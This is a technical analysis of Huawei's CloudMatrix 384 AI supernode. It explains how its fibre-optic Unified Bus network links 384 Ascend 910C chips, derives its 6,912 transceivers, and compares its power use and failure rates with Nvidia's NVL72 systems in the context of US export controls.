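# Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: using optical links to make up for weaker chips, and whether this makes AI clusters easier to detect

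## The parts of an AI cluster and the export controls behind Huawei's design

CloudMatrix 384 is a computing system for artificial intelligence (AI) that the Chinese technology company Huawei launched in April 2025. It connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors so tightly, through fibre-optic links, that software can treat them almost as one machine. By then US export controls had cut Huawei off from the best chips and chip factories, and each Ascend 910C had about a third of the computing power of Blackwell, the leading chip of the American company Nvidia. Huawei made up for this by using many more chips. The system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. This raises the question for AI governance of whether a country without the best chips must buy so many optical parts that outsiders could detect its AI clusters from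 the purchases.

### Why AI chips exchange data

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Huawei calls its own NPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least six chips, which leaves little memory for users' conversations. In practice, operators spread the model over many more chips. DeepSeek itself used groups of 144 Nvidia GPUs to generate answers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025), a technical paper by engineers at Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow.

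Some ways of splitting the work put little load on the network. Operators can give each group of chips its own batch of data (data parallelism) or its own stretch of the model's layers, like stations on an assembly line (pipeline parallelism). Tensor parallelism puts more load on the network because it cuts a single matrix multiplication into slices, one per chip, and the chips have to combine their partial results before any of them can continue.

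Expert parallelism is about as demanding. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to eight of them. If the experts are on different chips, each token's data must travel to eight experts and back at every such layer. The model has about sixty layers, and Huawei's engineers kept the time per token under 50 milliseconds, which leaves roughly one millisecond per layer for the round trip and the calculation.

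Training combines these methods and repeats the exchanges in reverse as the software works out how to adjust each parameter. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because the data have not arrived.

Builders of clusters therefore install two networks. The faster scale-up network joins a limited group of chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The slower scale-out network joins many such groups into a large cluster. Engineers try to keep the heavy traffic from tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up group and send lighter traffic over the scale-out network. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, attribute more than 80% of a data centre's bandwidth during training to the scale-up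 network.

In an ordinary cluster the scale-up group is one server, usually with eight chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 widens it to a rack of 72 Blackwell chips with copper cables between them. Huawei's word for such a group is supernode, and CloudMatrix 384 is a supernode of 384 chips across 16 racks. Suppose that one chip has to send 10 gigabytes to another, at the peak speed of the network:

- In DeepSeek's cluster of eight-chip servers, with links of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second between servers, the transfer to another server takes 200 milliseconds.
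- In an NVL72 it takes about 11 milliseconds within the rack, at 900 gigabytes per second, and 100 milliseconds to a chip in the next rack, at 100 gigabytes per second.
- In CloudMatrix 384, at about 400 gigabytes per second, it takes 25 milliseconds to any of the other 383 chips.

Huawei's network is less than half as fast as Nvidia's over short distances, but four times as fast when the work extends beyond a single Nvidia rack. Both scale-up networks are non-blocking, so all the chips can send at full speed at the same time.

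### Copper and fibre

Cable reach strongly affects the size of a scale-up group. Copper is cheap and reliable, and a passive copper cable needs no power supply of its own. But electrical pulses spread out as they travel along the wire, and they overlap if they follow each other fast enough. Quinn, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares this to speaking too quickly in an echoing room, where shouting does not help.

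A link consists of several parallel lanes, and the faster each lane runs, the shorter the distance copper can cover. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, Kohli and Teissier put the limit of a passive copper cable at about one metre. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* puts the limit for today's copper links at under two metres. Nvidia keeps its 72 chips within that reach by packing them into a single rack, with more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres.

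Fibre reaches tens of metres and, with the right lasers, kilometres. Chips work with electrical signals, though, so every fibre link needs a powered transceiver, or optical module, at each end. Quinn reports that an optical module draws roughly a hundred times the power of a one-metre passive copper cable. The modules are also extra parts that can break, and the Microsoft researchers write that optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper ones. Quinn cites a rule of thumb from the head of the network company Arista, which is to use copper where possible and optics only where necessary.

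The hundredfold ratio overstates the gap for a whole link. A passive cable draws almost nothing, but the chips at both ends need a lot of power to get a readable signal through it. Counting those chips, Kohli and Teissier put the total at 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for copper and 13.5 for an ordinary optical link, or 2.7 times as much. A link carrying 400 gigabytes per second would therefore use about 16 watts with copper and 43 with optics. Both they and the Microsoft team are promoting new kinds of optical link, so they have some reason to make today's options look bad, but nobody in the field disputes that optical links use more power than copper ones.

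### Inside a transceiver

One end of a transceiver slots into a server or a switch (the device that routes data between chips), and the other end takes the fibre. The electrical signal loses much of its strength crossing the circuit board to the module, so a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up. A laser then sends it down the fibre as changes in brightness. When light arrives from the fibre, a photodetector turns it into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens the current, and the DSP recovers the bits. A small controller runs the module. Manufacturers rate transceivers by speed, so a 400G module carries 400 gigabits per second each way and an 800G module carries twice that.

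The DSP uses about half of the module's power. Linear pluggable optics (LPO), the type in CloudMatrix 384, omit it and leave the chip or switch at each end to clean up the signal. This works only if the module's remaining parts distort the signal very little. The electronics outside the module also use more energy, which offsets some of the saving. In Kohli and Teissier's figures, the module's energy use falls from 10 picojoules per bit to 5, while that of the outside electronics rises from 3.5 to 5. The total for the link falls from 13.5 to 10, or about a quarter.

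Linear pluggable optics (LPO) was still new when Huawei adopted thousands of the modules. An industry group completed its specification for lanes of 100 gigabits per second only in 2025, and Lightwave's *LPO MSA releases Linear Pluggable Optical Modules specification* (2025) still described LPO as nascent. Near-packaged optics goes a step further by putting the optical parts on the circuit board beside the chip.

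### A common unit for computing power

The usual unit for comparing Ascend and Nvidia chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI instead compares its 16-bit operations with the H100's 989 trillion per second.

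*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the whole system at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This is 781 trillion per chip, or 0.79 H100e, and about 300 H100e for all 384 chips. Huawei's own results imply a similar speed. Zuo and colleagues report that the system processes 6,688 tokens per second per chip when reading a prompt, or 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of peak speed. Dividing the first number by the second gives a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, or 0.76 H100e.

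The H100e is based on a chip's rated performance and leaves out memory, networks and software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their ratings in real use than Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is less mature.

### How the controls left Huawei with the 910C

The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling controlled goods to the company. In 2020 it extended the rule to firms anywhere that use American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Practically every advanced chip factory uses such technology, so Huawei lost its legal access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US in 2022 restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and later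 negotiated similar limits on the machines with Japan and the Netherlands.

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore works without the newest machines. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

Huawei got around the 2020 rule and obtained most of the dies (pieces of silicon) for its Ascend 910C from TSMC. Each 910C contains two identical dies in one package. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. They count 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die Ascend 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the US House Select Committee on China (2025) gives a similar figure, nearly three million, and calls the buyer a Huawei shell company.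 Alper, reporting for Reuters, writes only that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo were later found in Huawei's processors.

The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several 910C chips and found TSMC dies and parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). These samples are too few to show what share of the dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues, who had the same kind of evidence earlier in the year, wrote that the vast majority came from TSMC.

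The Korean parts included high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the dies and feed them data. Each 910C needs eight stacks. The early controls focused on processors, and Chinese firms could buy this memory in huge volumes until the rules changed in December 2024, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks by then, enough for 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI starts from the same figure but assumes that a fifth went to other Chinese companies, and it expects the stock to run out in 2026.

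Huawei therefore had a limited supply of chips, each with about a third of a Blackwell's computing power. Both chips have two dies in a package, but Blackwell's are made on a newer TSMC process. Even if Huawei could not make each chip much stronger, it could connect more of them in a group. CloudMatrix 384 has 5.3 times as many chips as an NVL72, which gives it almost 1.8 times the computing power. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, objects that this compares one box with another, and that a country's total computing power matters more. He is right that connecting chips does not add computing power. The larger group only lets a demanding job use more chips before it has to use the slow network.

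It is harder to tell how far the export controls caused this design. Zuo and colleagues justify it on technical grounds and note that such a system takes several years to develop. Google, which faces no such controls, joins 9,216 of its own chips into a pod with a different and more economical layout. Nvidia presented a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but, according to Patel and colleagues, dropped it because it was expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could reject this approach and wait for a stronger chip in a copper rack, but Huawei had no such chip to wait for.

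Deng and Sun (2025) reported in *HUAWEI CLOUD technology may end computing power anxiety* that Huawei presented CloudMatrix 384 at its cloud division's conference in April 2025 and announced that one was already running in its data centre in Wuhu, in eastern China. Its 16 racks, at the usual width of 60 centimetres, would form a row almost ten metres long if placed side by side, but passive copper cables work over only one or two metres at the speeds its links use.

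## How CloudMatrix 384 is wired and why it needs 6,912 transceivers

Twelve of the 16 racks hold the Ascend chips, and the other four hold only switches. Each compute rack has four nodes (servers), each with eight Ascend 910C chips and four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare data and run ordinary software. The whole system has 48 nodes, 384 Ascend chips and 192 CPUs.

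Patel and colleagues place the four switching racks in the middle of the row. At 60 centimetres per rack, a compute rack at the end of the row is more than five metres from the farthest switching rack. Even a compute rack beside the switches is about 2.4 metres from the farthest switching rack, and the cable also has to run up out of one rack and down into the other. Every node has links to all four switching racks, so copper could have served at most a few of the shortest runs.

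### From the chip to the switching racks

The scale-up network that joins the 384 chips uses Unified Bus (UB), Huawei's own protocol. Zuo and colleagues describe two tiers of switches. The first tier is on each node's circuit board, where seven switch chips connect the eight Ascends and four CPUs. The second tier fills the four switching racks and connects the nodes to each other. Huawei's documentation page for the machine, titled with its product name, *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, describes the same two levels.

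Each of an Ascend 910C's two dies has seven UB links, and each link can send 224 gigabits, or 28 gigabytes, per second. A die can therefore send 7 × 28 = 196 gigabytes per second, and a chip can send 392. It can receive at the same speed while it sends. (Huawei's paper also gives 392 gigabytes per second for a single die, but that figure adds the two directions together.)

A node has 16 dies, and the numbers are consistent with each die having one link to each of the seven switch chips on the board. Each switch chip then receives up to 16 × 28 = 448 gigabytes per second from the dies. It also has 16 links out of the node, each running at 28 gigabytes per second, so it can send out 448 gigabytes per second as well.

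Those 16 links go to 16 different switch chips in the switching racks. The second tier has seven independent planes, one for each switch chip on a node's board, and each plane has 16 switch chips. That makes 112 second-tier switch chips, and each chip has 48 ports, one per node. Data that leaves a node on one plane stays on that plane until it reaches the destination node.

Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, so it can connect at most 48 nodes. With eight AI chips per node, this limits the supernode to 384 AI chips. To add a 49th node, Huawei would need switch chips with more ports or a third tier of switches.

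CloudMatrix 384 needs only 2,688 fibre links for UB because its chips share them through switches. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* calls this an "all-to-all mesh network", but a literal full mesh would have a separate cable for every pair of chips, which is 73,536 cables for 384 chips.

### Why all the chips can send at once

The first place where CloudMatrix 384 could block traffic is the exit from the node. The eight chips in a node can send 8 × 392 = 3,136 gigabytes per second, and the seven switch chips on the board can pass on 7 × 448 = 3,136 gigabytes per second. So nothing has to queue at the exit, even if every chip sends all its data to other nodes.

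Traffic could still pile up in the second tier. Suppose all 16 dies in one node send to another node at full speed on the same plane. Each second-tier switch chip has only one link to the receiving node, so if all 16 streams went through the same switch chip, they would share that link and each would run at a sixteenth of full speed. If each stream goes through a different switch chip, it has a link to itself and runs at full speed.

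The same trick works for any pattern of traffic if each die spreads its data evenly over the plane's 16 switch chips. The dies in a receiving node can take in at most 448 gigabytes per second on one plane. Each switch chip delivers at most a sixteenth of that, 28 gigabytes per second, which is the full capacity of its one link to the node. Zuo and colleagues call the layout Clos-like, after Charles Clos, who worked out the principle for telephone exchanges in the 1950s.

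A non-blocking network has enough wires, but data can still get stuck if the software spreads it unevenly, or if many dies send to the same die and its own links become the limit. Zuo and colleagues measured 164 gigabytes per second when a die read data from another node and 167 when it read from its own node. Writing was slower, at 135 and 137. Going to another node therefore barely reduces bandwidth, although all four speeds are well below the peak of 196. Short messages do take longer between nodes, with a 512-byte read taking 1.9 microseconds from another node and 1.2 from the same one.

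Expert parallelism tests the network harder because all the participating dies send data at once. In the step that combines the experts' results, each die reached 105 gigabytes per second in a group of 32 dies and 103 in a group of 256, as one would expect of a non-blocking network. The step that sends tokens out to the experts slowed from 62 to 54 gigabytes per second over the same range, which Zuo and colleagues treat as a weakness of their current software.

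The CPUs are also on the UB network, at about 160 gigabytes per second each, because Huawei pools their memory for all the chips to use. If a node's four CPUs and eight Ascends all sent data to other nodes at full speed, they would produce about 3,780 gigabytes per second, a fifth more than the node's links can carry. The network is therefore non-blocking only if the CPUs are left out of the count, as they usually are.

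### The two slower networks

UB works only within a supernode. Huawei calls the scale-out network that connects supernodes the RDMA plane. RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets a chip read or write memory in another machine without involving that machine's CPU. Each Ascend has one link to this network, which runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, about an eighth of the chip's UB speed. The CPUs have no link to it.

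The scale-out network uses Ethernet, the usual standard for data centres. Zuo and colleagues write that UB could also have carried this traffic, but Huawei chose Ethernet so that existing software would work immediately. Ethernet also lets a supernode exchange data with older equipment. Huawei's xDeepServe team describes such a setup in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), where servers with the earlier Ascend 910B process users' prompts and the 910C chips in the supernode generate the answers.

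The third network, the virtual private cloud (VPC) plane, connects the supernode to the rest of the data centre. It carries management traffic, stored files and users' requests. Each node has up to 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth on this plane, an eighth of its chips' combined bandwidth on the RDMA plane.

### Counting the transceivers

The links run over fibre once they leave the node. Each node has 7 × 16 = 112 outgoing UB links of 224 gigabits per second, and each 400G module carries two of them, so a node needs 56 modules. *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme*, a summary of the cabling plan by Architects' Tech Alliance, also lists 56 optical ports of 400G for UB on every node, plus eight for the scale-out network.

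At the other end, the fibres connect to 56 switches, 14 in each of the four switching racks, according to Architects' Tech Alliance. Zuo and colleagues also count 56 switches, each containing two switch chips, which gives the 112 chips of the second tier. So every node has one fibre link to each of the 56 switches.

With 56 fibre links per node, the 48 nodes have 48 × 56 = 2,688 links. Each link needs a module at each end, so the UB network uses 5,376 modules, or 14 for every Ascend chip.

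The scale-out network has far less bandwidth, but its data has to cross two sets of fibre links. Each chip has one 400G link to a first tier of Ethernet switches, which makes 384 links. Another 384 links connect these switches to a second tier, which joins the supernode to the rest of the cluster. With a module at each end, the 768 links need 1,536 modules, or four per chip.

| Part of the network | Fibre links | Modules | Modules per chip |
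|---|---|---|---|
| UB, from nodes to switching racks | 2,688 | 5,376 | 14 |
| Scale-out, from nodes to first-tier switches | 384 | 768 | 2 |
| Scale-out, from first-tier to second-tier switches | 384 | 768 | 2 |
| Total | 3,456 | 6,912 | 18 |

CloudMatrix 384's 6,912 transceivers work out to 18 per chip. Each chip's share of the links out of its node is eight, seven for UB and one for scale-out. Each link needs a module at both ends, so these take eight modules at the node and eight at the switches. The other two modules are on the link between the two tiers of Ethernet switches.

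Huawei's paper describes seven "high-speed transceivers" on each die, or 14 per chip. These are electrical circuits in the silicon, and are easy to confuse with the 14 optical modules per chip. The two counts match because two electrical links share one fibre link, and each fibre link needs two modules.

The total of 6,912 and the figure of 14 per chip come from Patel and colleagues. The split into 5,376 and 1,536 appears in Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?*, a digest that draws on their analysis. The digest makes at least one glaring error, describing a network "built on 16 800 modular switches" when the CloudEngine 16800 is a Huawei switch model. But its split adds up, and the UB part follows from Huawei's own description of the hardware. The four modules per chip for scale-out are less certain. Huawei confirms the 400-gigabit link per chip,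 which accounts for two of them, but the other two depend on how a customer builds the rest of the cluster.

For the same reason, not all of the 6,912 modules need to be inside the 16 racks. Zuo and colleagues mention only UB switches in the four switching racks, so the Ethernet switches and the modules plugged into them are probably elsewhere. A customer who ran a single supernode on its own would not need the second Ethernet tier and could manage with 6,144 modules. The total leaves out the VPC plane, but one 400G fibre link per node would add just 96 modules, too few to matter.

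### 400G or 800G

The bandwidth per chip provides a check on the transceiver count. Each chip's share of the UB links is seven 400G modules at its own end, which together carry 2,800 gigabits, or 350 gigabytes, per second. Huawei's figure is 392 gigabytes per second, 12% higher.

The 12% gap probably comes from how speeds are labeled. A module's nominal speed covers only useful data, and a standard 400G Ethernet module sends about 425 gigabits per second because it adds bits for error correction. Huawei's figure works out to 448 gigabits per second per module, so its links may run slightly faster than the Ethernet standard, and the figure may include bits that carry no useful data. A wrong module count would leave a much bigger gap.

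Tom's Hardware reports the same number of modules but rates each at 800 gigabits per second, which would double the system's optical capacity. That rating cannot be right, because seven 800G modules would give each chip 700 gigabytes per second, nearly twice the speed Huawei states. The article's own table also lists 2,800 gigabits per second per chip, which is seven times 400. Patel and colleagues, whose analysis the article is based on, write 400G, as does Architects' Tech Alliance. The 800 may have come from adding the two directions of a 400G module.

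Sources also differ on the kind of module. Patel and colleagues write that CloudMatrix 384 uses LPO modules, which have no signal processor, while the cabling plan specifies "SR8" modules, a standard short-reach type. Both can be true, because SR8 refers to the light and the fibre, and LPO to the electronics inside. An SR8 module splits its signal over eight lanes and uses a separate fibre for each lane in each direction, so one link takes 16 fibres and the whole UB network has about 43,000. SR8 modules reach 100 metres, and for longer distances Architects' Tech Alliance recommends FR4 modules, which reach two kilometres.

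If the modules are SR8, each lane carries about 56 gigabits per second, roughly half the speed for which the industry group wrote its LPO specification. Slower signals suffer less distortion, so it would be easier to leave out the signal processor. But the evidence that Huawei did so comes only from Patel and colleagues, since Tom's Hardware took it from them. Huawei's (2025) slides from the chip conference Hot Chips label the optical links of its later 8,192-chip design "LPO/DPO". DPO appears to stand for modules with a signal processor, so the company may well use both. The choice affects the modules' power use but not their number.

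### What "all-optical" means

Patel and colleagues describe the design as "100% Optics, 0% Copper". Epoch AI instead says that CloudMatrix 384 uses copper within a rack and optical links between racks, although its table of supernodes lists the network simply as optical.

According to the cabling plan, a compute rack has four nodes with 56 UB ports each, and all 224 ports connect to the switching racks. This leaves no UB ports for a copper cable between two nodes in the same rack. Even data sent from a chip to the node just above it travels by fibre to a switching rack and back. The UB network's copper is on the circuit boards inside each node, where it connects the chips to the seven switch chips, and inside the switches. Epoch AI's description would be accurate with "node" in place of "rack".

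The links inside a node are electrical, so "all-optical" is true only of the cables. Each chip can reach seven others over the circuit board and the remaining 376 only by fibre. A chip that exchanged data evenly with all the others would send 98% of it through optical modules.

The switching is electrical too, so data travelling between nodes changes from electricity to light and back twice. It passes through four modules, one at the sending node, one at the entrance of the second-tier switch, one at its exit and one at the receiving node.

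The disagreement with Epoch AI does not affect the number of transceivers. If Huawei had put an extra switch in each compute rack and connected the four nodes to it with copper, the rack's 32 chips could still send 32 × 392 = 12,544 gigabytes per second to other racks, and a non-blocking network would have to carry all of it. That would take the same 224 fibre links. Copper inside the rack saves optics only if the designers accept a slower connection between racks, as Nvidia does with the NVL72.

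### What the number depends on

The count for each network follows from a short formula:

modules per chip = 2 × (number of tiers linked by fibre) × (chip's bandwidth ÷ module's speed) ÷ (oversubscription)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each link needs a module at both ends. Oversubscription is the ratio between what the chips can send and what the links above them can carry, and it is 1 in a non-blocking network. The formula gives 2 × 1 × 7 ÷ 1 = 14 modules per chip for UB and 2 × 2 × 1 ÷ 1 = 4 for the scale-out network. The scale-out network provides only 11% of a chip's bandwidth but uses 22% of the modules, because its data crosses two sets of fibre links.

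Huawei could have saved the most transceivers by giving up the non-blocking second tier. With half as many links out of each node (an oversubscription of 2), the UB network would need 2,688 modules instead of 5,376. Chips in the same node could still exchange data at 392 gigabytes per second. If all the chips sent data to other nodes at once, each would get 196 gigabytes per second, almost four times what each of DeepSeek's chips had between servers. With a quarter of the links, each chip would get 98 gigabytes per second, about the same as an Nvidia chip gets between NVL72 racks.

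| Design | Modules per chip | Modules in total | Speed between nodes when all chips send (gigabytes per second per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 18 | 6,912 | 392 |
| Half the UB links out of each node | 11 | 4,224 | 196 |
| A quarter of the UB links | 7.5 | 2,880 | 98 |
| No separate scale-out network | 14 | 5,376 | 392 |
| 800G modules throughout | 9 | 3,456 | 392 |
| 192 chips | 18 | 3,456 | 392 |
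| 768 chips, with a third tier of UB switches | 32 | 24,576 | 392 |

Zuo and colleagues expect that future systems could drop the scale-out network and carry its traffic on the VPC plane, since much less traffic passes between supernodes than inside them. This would save at most four modules per chip, and fewer in practice, because the VPC plane would need more links.

Using 800G modules would halve the number of transceivers without changing the network's capacity. Estimating computing power from transceiver purchases therefore requires knowing the modules' speed as well as their number.

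Zuo and colleagues find that supernodes of 192, 288 and 384 chips need the same number of switches per chip. The number of modules per chip is also the same, because each node has 56 fibre links whether the supernode has 24 nodes or 48. Sizes in between leave some switch ports empty, 11% of them with 256 chips. Huawei's 384 chips are the most that two tiers can connect with these switch chips, because the second-tier switches then have no free ports. A larger supernode would need a third tier, and keeping the network non-blocking would take another seven fibre links per chip, and so another 14 modules.

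The number of transceivers does not depend on the chips' computing power. If Huawei replaced each 910C with a chip three times as fast and kept the same links, the supernode would still need 6,912 transceivers, although its chips would spend more of their time waiting for data.

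## What the design costs in chips, power and failures

Huawei's design makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. The number needed is the performance target for the whole system divided by the performance of one chip. Everything that comes with each chip, such as memory, electricity use and transceivers, grows in proportion.

Huawei's target in 2025 was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a copper-wired rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware lists the main specifications of the Blackwell and Ascend chips, and Huawei's paper gives the Ascend's network speed.

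| | One Ascend 910C | One Blackwell | CloudMatrix 384 compared with one NVL72 | Ascends needed to match one NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | 780 | 2,500 | 1.7 times | 231 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 8 | 2.1 times | 180 |
| Scale-up bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 392 | 900 | 2.3 times | 165 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 128 | 192 | 3.6 times | 108 |

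CloudMatrix 384 has 5.3 times as many chips as the NVL72, each with 31% of a Blackwell's speed. Together they perform 300,000 trillion operations per second, 1.7 times the NVL72's 180,000. (Rounding 31% up to a third gives the "almost 1.8 times" mentioned earlier.) Huawei could have matched the NVL72 on every measure with 231 chips, or 29 nodes. It installed 48 nodes, so the extra chips, power use and failures are partly due to the system's larger size.

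The Ascend trails Nvidia's chip most in arithmetic speed and least in memory capacity, so a system with enough Ascends to match Nvidia's arithmetic speed has about twice the memory. The extra memory helps with large models and long conversations, but memory is one of the parts Huawei finds hardest to get.

### Where the power goes

Huawei has not published the system's power use, so every figure is an outside estimate. Patel and colleagues estimate that it uses 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72. Tom's Hardware, working from their analysis, gives 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix 384 and 145 for the NVL72, a ratio of 3.9. Architects' Tech Alliance cites the same analysts for a figure close to 500 kilowatts, and China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026), a translated post from the Chinese app WeChat, estimates 350 to 500 kilowatts.

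The 559-kilowatt figure is the most useful of these because it comes with a matching figure for Nvidia. Both figures seem to include equipment outside the compute racks, since a GB200 NVL72 rack is designed for only 120 kilowatts, according to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026). Comparing 559 with 120 kilowatts would therefore overstate the gap in power use.

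CloudMatrix 384 uses 1.87 watts for each trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.3 times as much as the NVL72's 0.81 watts (Patel and colleagues write 2.5 times). Even if CloudMatrix drew only 350 kilowatts, it would need 45% more power than the NVL72 for the same arithmetic. Its total power is about four times the NVL72's because it has 1.7 times the computing capacity and uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of capacity.

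The 6,912 optical transceivers use only about 8% of the system's power, or 45 kilowatts, based on Architects' Tech Alliance's figure of about 6.5 watts per module. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, put an ordinary 800G module at 16 to 17 watts and expect linear pluggable optics, which omit the signal processor, to save about 36%. A 400G module would then use about 8 watts with a signal processor and 5 without, so the transceivers' share is between 6% and 10% whichever type Huawei chose. Optics take about 4% of the power in the large Nvidia cluster that Patel and colleagues model, where the scale-up network is copper. If Huawei's modules used no power, its system would still need 2.1 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's.

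The switches probably use more power than the optical modules. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* assumes that the switches in an NVL72 use 15 kilowatts, as Nvidia has not published a figure. CloudMatrix 384 has 2.3 times the scale-up bandwidth, and data travelling between nodes passes through three switch chips, compared with one in Nvidia's rack. If Huawei's switches were as efficient as Nvidia's, they would use about seven times as much power, or 107 kilowatts. With the optics, that makes roughly 150 kilowatts, a little over a quarter of the system's total. This is a rough estimate, but Architects' Tech Alliance also reports that the scale-up network uses more than ten times as much power as the NVL72's.

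About 400 kilowatts remain for the chips, their CPUs and cooling, or a little over a kilowatt per Ascend. Most of the inefficiency therefore comes from the processors, which Huawei's suppliers make on an older process than the one used for Blackwell.

### Against Nvidia's 2026 systems

The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, overtakes CloudMatrix 384 in computing power, with about 600 H100e to its 300. The Rubin figure is based on a claim by Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote by one of Huawei's chairmen, that Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack. The Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips and a rating of 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, which implies about 1.2 million trillion for one Rubin rack.

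The Rubin rack also has more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 2025 system, 1,584 terabytes per second against 1,229, according to Epoch AI's figures for the chip. Huawei's system still has more than twice the memory capacity, 49 terabytes against about 21, and slightly more scale-up bandwidth, 150 terabytes per second against 130.

| System | Chips | Computing power (H100e) | Power (kilowatts) | Kilowatts per H100e |
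|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 559 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 145 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, one compute cabinet | 64 | 30 | about 100 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 600 | about 220 | 0.4 |

The figures for the two newer systems cover only the rack. The 220-kilowatt figure is an estimate because Nvidia has not published the Rubin rack's power. When equipment outside the rack is included, CloudMatrix 384 uses four to five times as much power per operation as Rubin.

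The Atlas 950 appears even less power-efficient than CloudMatrix 384. Huawei lists its compute cabinet at about 100 kilowatts for 58,800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is nearly twice the power per operation. The 100 kilowatts may be a maximum that the cabinet rarely reaches. But a drop in efficiency is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shrank the chip's dies from about 665 square millimetres to 400 so that SMIC could make them with fewer defects. The new chip also has faster memory and 2.5 times the network bandwidth, which use power without adding operations.

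Compensating for weaker chips has become much harder as a result. In 2025 Huawei needed 3.2 Ascends to match one Blackwell. The Atlas 950 uses 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's system for 6.7 times the computing power, so it takes 17 Ascends to match one Rubin. Xu's comparison puts the ratio of processors at 56.8 because it counts each Rubin as two chips, one for each die in the package.

### Two transceiver failures a day

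Huawei's *StarryLink Optical Module*, a product page for its transceivers, gives an annual failure rate of 4 per 1,000 modules. At that rate, an ordinary cluster of 10,000 chips with 25,000 modules would have 100 failures a year, or one every 3.6 days. Huawei puts the average recovery time at two hours.

At the same rate, CloudMatrix 384 would lose about 28 modules a year (6,912 × 0.004), or one every 13 days. It would have about a 10% chance of getting through a month without a failure. A cluster of 26 supernodes, with almost 10,000 chips, has about 180,000 modules, so it would have about 720 failures a year, or two a day.

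If every failure stopped the whole cluster for two hours, it would be idle 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the ordinary one. Huawei estimates that failures cost the ordinary cluster 1.4 million yuan a day, which works out at about 250 yuan ($35) per lost chip-hour, many times the price of renting a chip. Huawei sells the more reliable modules recommended on the page, so it has a motive to make the problem look expensive.

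The supernode design appears to add many repairs without necessarily adding many stoppages. Each node has 56 fibre links on the Unified Bus (UB) network, so a failed module there removes less than 2% of the node's bandwidth if the software can route around it. The scale-out network is more fragile because each Ascend has only one 400G link to it. In a 10,000-chip cluster, the modules on those links would fail about 80 times a year, and each failure would cut a chip off from other supernodes.

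Evidence from other clusters also suggests that a faulty transceiver can do more harm on a server's network card than on a switch. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes training clusters whose networks spread each chip's traffic over many paths. When a transceiver on a switch malfunctioned and its four links dropped in and out, the training job lost about 25% of its throughput for a minute and then recovered. But the job could not survive the same fault in the transceiver on a server's network card, which took down all of the card's ports at once.

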